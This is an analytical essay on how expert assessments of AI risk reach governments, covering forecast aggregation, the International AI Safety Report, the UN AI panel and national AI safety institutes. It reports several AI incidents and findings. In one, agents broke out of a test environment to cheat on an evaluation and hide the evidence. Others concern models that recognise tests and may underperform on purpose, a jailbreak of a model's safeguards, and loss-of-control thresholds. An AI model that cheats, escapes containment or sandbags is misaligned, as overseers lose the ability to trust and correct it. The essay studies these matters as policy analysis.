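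Small changes in belief can still affect behavior. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told people in the Czech Republic that about 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, though many had thought only half did. Nine months later, the vaccination rate was about 4 percentage points higher among those they told. But getting vaccinated is a free and personal decision, unlike supporting a costly law.

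Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. Officials may already know what scientists think, which would leave less to correct, or they may find agreement more useful because they have to defend their decisions. The experiments do not show which is true. A central body can also only report a consensus accurately where one exists, and AI researchers do not agree on the risk of extinction. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

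### What averaging does to a lone alarm

Experts can combine their judgements without agreeing on a text. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community funded a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who had earlier proposed scoring intelligence agencies for accuracy, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers made more accurate forecasts when they were trained in probability and when they worked in teams. To combine their forecasts, the project gave extra weight to people with good records, then moved the average probability closer to 0 or 100%.

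The last step is included because forecasters often have different evidence. If several people each say 70% based on separate evidence, someone who had all of it would be more than 70% sure. A common adjustment turns an average p into pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%.

The same step can hide a warning about something unlikely. Suppose nine forecasters give a disaster a 2% chance and a tenth gives it 50%. The median is 2%, the same as it would be without the tenth forecaster. The mean is about 7%, which at least reflects the tenth forecaster's concern. The adjustment with a = 2 then reduces that mean to 0.5%, lower than any of the ten forecasts. This would be reasonable if all ten had separate evidence that the disaster was unlikely, but not if nine of them had read the same reports.

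Tournaments would be slow to expose such a mistake. They usually score forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a disaster is 5%, a forecaster who says 0.5% loses about 0.002 points on average compared with one who says 5%. The average penalty for saying 30% when the true chance is 70% is about 80 times as large. A method can therefore win a tournament on ordinary political questions and still be poor at forecasting rare catastrophes. A central body could avoid the problem by publishing the individual forecasts next to the average.

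### Dissenters and weighted experts

A different weakness of meetings is that people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In "hidden profile" experiments, researchers give each member of a group some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best answer only by combining them. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Evidently, people who hold different pieces of evidence don't always combine them when they meet.

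Dissent can help a group, especially when it is sincere. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with appointed devil's advocates. The sincere dissenters prompted more solutions and more original ones. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found something similar with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Real disagreement made groups less inclined to look only for information that supported their view, and it did so more effectively than devil's advocacy.

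A meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. But the evidence that assigned dissent is weaker than sincere dissent may help to explain why Israeli officers could set aside the papers of their devil's-advocate unit. It also suggests that a panel should recruit some members who take an extreme outcome seriously, rather than rely on assigning that view to someone who doesn't hold it.

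Structured expert elicitation keeps such views by giving them a weight. In Roger Cooke's version, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, giving for each a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about 90% of the time. The organisers then use those weights to average everyone's probabilities on the real question, so the experts don't have to persuade one another. If an expert with a fifth of the weight gives an outcome a 10% chance and the others give it none, the combined estimate is 2%.

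Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019), including Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, used this method with 22 ice-sheet experts. For a world 5°C warmer, they put the 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 at 0.6 to 2.4 metres. The IPCC drew on this work for the extreme case in its sixth assessment, so the method helped get a minority possibility into a text that governments approved. The method's weakness is that an expert who does badly on the test questions can get no weight, and performance on those questions may be a poor guide to how well someone can judge a collapse that nobody has seen.

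### From tax letters to disputed dangers

The experiments on officials are an optimistic guide to how governments would respond to AI warnings. Reminder letters were cheap, had no organised opponents and had already been tested by other governments, whereas nobody can run trials of an AI catastrophe. American cities still left most of their tested improvements unused, so it would be surprising if governments were quicker to adopt expensive rules on weaker evidence. However, a frightening danger might get the attention from leaders that city employees said they lacked.

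People may also interpret evidence about a disputed danger according to what they already believe. In an experiment summarised in The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believed in man-made climate change changed their beliefs much more after unexpectedly bad news than after good news. Those who doubted it did the opposite. A report that honestly presents a wide range of findings could therefore push such groups further apart.

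Experts have trouble agreeing on AI even when they have months to talk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to make forecasts and persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their discussions did little to close the gap. Both groups also underestimated some kinds of progress. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason not to rely only on the superforecasters, despite their record on other subjects, though it doesn't establish who is right about extinction.

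In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails with a story or with expert information drew more clicks and webinar registrations than emails that only described the think tank, and stories did about as well as expert information. The experiment measured whether legislators paid attention, not whether they believed the emails or acted on them.

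None of these experiments gave officials a joint assessment of AI risk. Researchers could test one by giving some legislators' staff the full report, some a summary and some only the underlying studies, then asking them all how likely they thought various harms were. Measuring the effect on what whole countries do would be much harder, because there are far fewer of them. The Brazilian experiment had 1,818 municipalities and could only just detect a 10-point effect. With the IPCC's 195 member governments, the margin of error would be about three times as wide.

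## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Governments already have two joint assessments of AI risk. The International AI Safety Report has appeared twice, in January 2025 and February 2026, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Neither body recommends policies or lets governments edit its text, whereas IPCC scientists have to share control of their summary with governments. The two bodies therefore offer some evidence of what happens to a warning when experts keep control of the summary.

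### Two answers to the call for an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018, France and Canada announced an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, but it became a looser partnership of governments. In 2023, a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, revived the idea. That November, governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. A UN advisory body called for a permanent panel in 2024, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025.

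The Report's writers have fairly wide discretion over its content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how a team of more than 30 produced the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. Advisers from governments and international organisations, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a full draft. The writers considered all the comments and used the ones they thought appropriate. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one adviser. These advisers could give technical feedback but could not veto any of the text.

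The British government commissioned the Report, and the Crown owns the copyright. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. They serve in a personal capacity. A UN office under the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat. According to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The panel lists its donors at the end of its preliminary report. Its mandate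 excludes military uses of AI.

| | AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | They nominate advisers, not writers | They appoint all 40 members | They nominate authors and elect the bureau that picks them |
| Governments' part in the text | They comment through their advisers | They have no right to approve it | They comment on drafts and approve every line of the summary |
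| Usual interval | A year, with two short updates in 2025 | A year, with thematic briefs in between | Five to eight years |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Climate science, impacts and responses |

Governments have most influence over the UN panel when they choose its members, before it starts work. They can give input during the drafting of the Report but have no veto. No government can hold up a sentence about AI agents in either of these texts for days, as an oil exporter can with a sentence about emissions in a climate report.

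The drawback is that no government has committed itself to anything in them, and it is hard to find even an individual who has. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Report, but according to its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views, those of any particular writer or adviser, or those of the governments that supported it. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a similar disclaimer. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse all of it. Such disclaimers are sensible when many people write one text, but they leave a minister with nobody to question about a particular finding.

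### Acting too early or too late

Both bodies organise their advice around the evidence dilemma. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI becomes more capable quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The UN panel says more starkly that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision that depended on it.

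The usual argument for waiting is that evidence improves with time. The panel gives several reasons to doubt that this holds for AI:

- Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and officials mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
- The best models now get almost everything right on many tests, which then cannot tell a very capable model from a better one.
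- Some models recognise that they are in a test, and could do deliberately badly on questions about dangerous abilities.
- Agents carry out long tasks with many tools, and methods for testing them are immature.

The last three problems probably get worse as models improve. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025. A government that waits a year may therefore know less about the models then on sale, even if it knows more about the previous year's models.

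Still, the dilemma is less severe for some early measures than for others. A rule that makes companies report incidents puts little burden on them and produces the missing evidence, and a legislature can repeal it. Halting the release of a model does far more harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

Another way to ease the dilemma is to agree on the response in advance. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions "if-then" commitments, under which a company or government agrees now on what it will do if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. People can then argue about the warning threshold before anyone knows whose product will cross it. These commitments don't help if tests miss the ability, and both bodies distrust the tests. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to more realistic tests, methods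 for looking inside models, and monitoring after release.

### Loss of control in two vocabularies

In February 2026 the Report's summary defined loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It said that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

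The UN panel expressed more concern in its preliminary report. It found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already did not. Hugging Face was then attacked. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on that incident, and Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had occurred together in a real system.

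The evidence changed a good deal in the seven months between the February summary and the September statement, but so did the definition of loss of control. A minister who read one and then the other would think the evidence had changed completely. The brief counts as loss of control any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that test for several days in July, but they didn't meet the Report's test, because OpenAI regained control. *AI会否失控毁灭人类*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, explains this better than either body does. It distinguishes one break-in by a research model from a system that could hold on to resources and stop people from intervening, and notes that the February finding described only the situation at the time.

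Experts use the term in both senses too. In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the Report, said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He may have changed his mind since February, or he may have been using the panel's broader meaning. The two central bodies share a chair and could have agreed on a definition, which would have made the warning easier to understand with little effort.

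The September brief is much better at explaining why the incident was unusual. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the main passages. An ordinary system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and making it more competent usually helps. Making a misaligned system more competent can make things worse, because its actions work together towards a goal its user does not want. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment because they were trying to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, which required internet access. An official without a technical background can understand this and see why waiting for a better model isn't a solution.

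The web page introducing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* states that the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The press release offered two interpretations of the incident. One is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions.

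News coverage repeated the alarm more than these doubts. The press release also claimed that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The last word appeared in the headline at Common Dreams and in the first sentence of dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Neither article mentioned that the panel had declined to estimate a probability. This is uncertainty absorption by journalists, and it made the warning stronger. If the press release had put an IPCC-style confidence level next to the claim, the articles might have included it, or careful reporters might at least have had something to quote.

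### Cyberattack and the problem of chapters

The two bodies agree more closely on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues' summary states that AI can find software weaknesses and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked attackers are using it. It cites a competition in which an agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software, but says it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The UN panel's summary also notes that criminals have used AI in attacks, and adds that advanced systems may allow novices to do the same.

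Neither summary attaches a probability or a confidence level to any of this. "Uncertain" could mean that attackers have a slight advantage or that nobody knows who has the advantage. A reader of the summary also cannot tell how many false alarms the agent raised or how hard the weaknesses were to find, so the 77% is less informative than it looks. The IPCC's scale, despite its faults, would have forced the writers to decide how sure they were.

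The way the Report sorts its evidence may matter more. Its summary puts cyberattacks under malicious use, meaning harm that people do with AI, and loss of control under malfunctions. The Hugging Face attack fit both categories because it was a serious cyberattack that no human had ordered. In February, the same summary reported that agents were working more independently, finding loopholes in evaluations and telling tests from real use. These were warning signs, but the summary lists them under a risk that current systems could not yet pose, and the evidence on hacking is in another section. A body set up to combine scattered evidence can separate some of it again when it divides the work into chapters. The September brief did not have this problem because it started from a single event.

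### How quickly half an hour went out of date

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. One of its headline findings was that agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This matches the stricter of two measures that METR publishes, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The looser measure uses a 50% success rate and gives much longer figures, so comparing the Report's half hour with a later figure on that measure would make the finding look more dated than it is.

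The UN panel's preliminary report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Starting from half an hour at the beginning of December 2025, this gives:

| Date | Months since the evidence ended | Slow growth (doubling every 7 months) | Fast growth (doubling every 4 months) |
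|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, early February 2026 | 2 | 37 minutes | 42 minutes |
| End of May 2026 | 6 | 54 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Early December 2026 | 12 | 98 minutes | 4 hours |
| Early February 2027 | 14 | 2 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes |

These are extrapolations, but METR's looser measure allows a partial check. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. METR's May chart put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least a threefold rise in about half a year, slightly above the fast column. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the December row is harder to check.

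So by the time a third edition is due, a government still relying on the second would be using a figure between four and eleven times too low. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article about the second edition in Kenya's Standard, shows how long old figures stay in use. It repeats the estimate that 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, though the UN panel's July report already put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion.

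The International AI Safety Report (2025) introduced short Key Updates on 15 October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made the same argument publicly in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in late November.

Regular updates would close most of the gap. If one came out every three months and took two months to prepare, the latest update's evidence would never be more than five months old, and the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of about two at worst. The 2025 updates were less regular, with the first coming more than eight months after the first edition. The second came about six weeks later, but it covered technical safeguards and risk management and did not reassess what AI could do.

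Updating figures is also easier than reconsidering conclusions, which takes judgement as well as new data. By July, the conclusion that most needed reconsidering was that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. The UN panel did well here. It released its brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions at the same address. The brief appeared two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack and less than four weeks after METR and Redwood reported on it. That is very fast for 40 people from 37 countries, and it would hardly have been possible if governments had had to agree on the wording.

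But the brief drew on what companies and investigators had already disclosed. Governments learned about the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI in July, and two months later the panel told them what it might mean. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the panel had no right to ask for that record. Interim updates can shorten the delay between publication and assessment, but in most of the 2026 cases this was the smaller part of the total delay.

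### Disagreement and independence

Researchers including Tucker and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum criticise such assessments for smoothing over disagreement and leaving their independence unclear. The Report offers some support for the first criticism. Its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. They cannot all agree about loss of control, but the summary gives a single account of it, and the introduction says only that contributors "differ on some points". The summary handles jobs better because it sets out what each camp of economists expects, though it doesn't say how many are in each.

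The Report does acknowledge uncertainty about the future of AI. It includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress, along with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and a list of evidence gaps in each section. But it doesn't show which experts hold which view. Sherman Kent's footnotes showed this for intelligence estimates in far less space. Concern about reputations may explain the omission, but an anonymous table of each contributor's probabilities for the main risks would avoid that problem.

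Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher in the Report's own writing group, also argues that AI policy has synthesis but no process for forming consensus. Such a process would bring together experts who disagree, find out which piece of evidence divides them and record what they now accept. The UN panel's mandate covers this in principle, since it includes documenting both consensus and disagreement. But so far the panel has published a text that its members broadly accept, which tells readers little about where they disagree. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction risk, so a better process might only describe the disagreement more clearly, though policymakers would still find that useful.

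Independence is harder to judge. Part of the Report's secretariat is inside a British government institute that tests AI models, and the Report's writers have to weigh that institute's findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the 18 industry reviewers. On the UN panel, Joëlle Barral has led research at Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. The experts who know most about advanced AI have often worked for the companies that build it. Both bodies name their contributors, so outsiders can look for conflicts of interest.

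The two bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. Besides Bengio, panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir work on the Report, as senior advisers. Both bodies use the phrase "evidence dilemma" and rely on a small pool of public tests. When the UN panel reaches the same conclusion as the Report, that agreement therefore adds little evidence, and governments should give it much less weight than an independent second opinion.

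### Whose evidence, and whose fault

Much of that evidence comes from the developers. In the second edition's list of twelve language models, eleven of the references have the asterisk that marks sources from AI companies. That is natural in a list of products, but it is more concerning that the Report's main evidence about real cyberattacks is "security analyses by AI companies", and that its warning about biological weapons depends on what several companies could not rule out in their own tests. The asterisks at least let readers discount such claims. The UN panel complains that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Neither body can do much more, because neither can demand records or run tests.

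Other critics think that such reports neglect human responsibility. An official who reads that agents pursued their own goal may not consider the people who set up the evaluation. At OpenAI, for example, staff let an evaluation continue in June after an alert. The September brief partly meets this objection by listing failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, for all of which people were responsible. However, the press release says only that basic practices "were overlooked", not who overlooked them. Human error and misaligned agents are compatible explanations, and a regulator who hears only about misaligned agents may forget to ask who approved the test.

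The complaint about present harms applies mainly to the Report. Its second edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks. It kept fraud, sexual deepfakes and jobs. Bengio and colleagues justify the narrower scope partly by pointing to the UN panel, which covers human rights, children and culture. The division of labour is reasonable, but the panel's summary covers so much that a hurried minister could easily finish it without knowing which problem is most urgent. In three pages, it moves from protein structures and breast cancer screening to deepfakes, inequality and possible catastrophe.

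The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes an "IPCC for AI" altogether. A serious argument for this position is that an official body can give one reading of weak evidence undeserved authority, and governments may then regulate based on it. AI researchers lack the decades of measurements and well-tested physics that climate scientists had before the IPCC began.

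That argument counts most against a single body with government endorsement, and neither of these bodies has that endorsement. Nobody has to accept their findings, and companies, think tanks and national institutes regularly publish rival assessments. Without a synthesis, ministers would still act on someone's reading of the evidence, probably that of whoever had the best access to them. But the objection is a good reason to keep more than one body and to stop them from sharing a chair for long.

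### From circulation to influence

Governments have clearly received both assessments. The British technology minister Kanishka Narayan promised to show the safety report's second edition at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page last updated in June 2026, summarises it and names Australia's adviser. The UN panel's mandate gives it an audience, because its reports inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report five days before the first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, and expected more than 30 members to attend and explain it. That left 193 governments little time to read the 60-page report, though a first comprehensive one is due in 2027.

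Australia's experience shows that circulating international assessments does not guarantee that officials will share warnings with each other. Australia had an adviser on the Report and a member on the UN panel, and its government had put the Report's findings on an official website. Yet the officials who handled the Medicare breach did not at first think of telling their own AI Safety Institute. Evidently, OpenAI's email went to different people from those who read the international assessments.

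The United States is the most important absentee. It took part in the first edition of the Report but is not among the countries that nominated advisers for the second. According to Time magazine, American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The United States then voted against the UN panel's membership. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Even so, two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel, and American researchers helped to write the Report. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, the US government is the best placed to act on these warnings, but it also has the least reason to feel bound by them.

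Other governments were more receptive that week. On the day the panel released its brief, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human control and called for states to explore a new international institution. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed both documents. The brief may have strengthened these governments' case, but they had probably already decided to make it, because diplomats usually negotiate such declarations for weeks and the incidents had been in the news since July. The United States and China also agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This would partly address a problem the panel had identified, that no single country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. However, Trump's remarks make it unlikely that he got the idea from the UN.

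The International AI Safety Report's most likely influence on a law is in California. In June 2025 an expert group that the governor had convened published a report on frontier AI policy, which cited the first edition of the International AI Safety Report and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. State legislators drew on the group's advice for the law that now requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's lead writers, also belong to the writing group for the International AI Safety Report's second edition, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California group's leaders, reviewed that edition informally. They might well have given the state the same advice without the International AI Safety Report.

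## National AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can assess only what others publish or choose to send them. National AI safety institutes also test models themselves. Their staff might have a model attack a simulated computer network, or look for prompts that get past its safeguards. They combine evidence too, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in a December 2025 report that pooled two years of its own tests on more than 30 models.

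Unlike a panel that only reviews existing evidence, an institute can run tests to produce evidence that is missing. But the institute may be the only body with the results, so a government that stops it from publishing can hide the evidence as well as the assessment.

### How the two institutes compare

Neither institute has a statutory basis. The British government set up its institute in 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has to listen to it.

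The British institute has a much larger budget and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press (AP), gives the American budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer adds to the American budget half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

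Both institutes see unreleased models only if the developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to their major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency or cover every leading company. The British institute seems to do more with its access. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the companies write those documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

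The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and hold back anything commercially confidential or sensitive for national security. Because it is part of a ministry, a minister could presumably stop it from publishing a report.

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute | Part of NIST, with no statute |
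| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10–15 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Control of publication | The institute selects results, and ministers answer for it | White House officials reportedly told it to stop in June 2026 |
| Link to the head of government | Its technology chief also advises the prime minister | Staff reportedly report informally to a White House office |

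### A British test reaches ministers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The British institute tested it against a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The institute published these results within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. It noted that the simulated network had no defenders, so the test could not show whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

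Within days, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, sent business leaders an open letter that drew on the institute's work. They urged companies to discuss cyber security at board level and to follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre. The technical finding thus reached ministers, and through them the public, faster than either international body could have delivered it.

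The letter took little effort, however, and ministers already had a routine for it, having written to large companies about cyber security the previous October. American cities were likewise far more willing to reword a letter they already sent than to start a new one. A law on the most powerful models would have been a much bigger step. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of these models before it won the 2024 election, but the government had introduced no frontier AI bill by September 2026. It did have a cyber security bill before Parliament, but had introduced it before the test.

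Ministers put the work on the possible victims of an attack and asked nothing new of the companies that build the models. They may still have believed the finding, and decided that British companies needed to repair their systems whatever Parliament did about American developers.

### CAISI loses a director and its voice

In the same month, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the job after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

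On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies set a threshold for how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
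2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold, and the NSA's director decides.
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The agencies must consult NIST on the design of the process, but NIST isn't among the offices the NSA's director consults about a particular model. The order never mentions CAISI. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell Congress or the public anything.

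Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers. The secrecy is also a problem, because outsiders can't argue about whether a warning threshold is too high or too low without knowing what it is. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased.

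Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, a week after the order, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's report was based on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing models for the government. Some officials reportedly complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

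Members of Congress later repeated the claim, but they cited the Journal, so their letters don't confirm it independently. The halt in the center's research publications, which ABC News reported in November, is better confirmation.

The halt was not total, and the public still learned some of CAISI's findings, but through a foreign government and a company that sells testing services. In July CAISI and the British institute jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Later the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on the questions, and that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful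 use.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

The most dramatic American response to an AI warning began that same week, with little involvement from CAISI. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for ways round those safeguards.

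Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about it. The account of what followed in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relies largely on unnamed sources. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, but the government acted against only one developer.

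Accounts conflict about what happened the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Soon after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

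A warning that reached the Treasury Secretary on Thursday had shut down a commercial product worldwide by Friday night. The government clearly heard the warning, but the evidence behind it looks weak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

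Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She had received the report from Anthropic, but she was an outside expert and spoke on the record. The government never published its own evidence. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the jailbreak. He denied any link with the company's earlier disputes with the government, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

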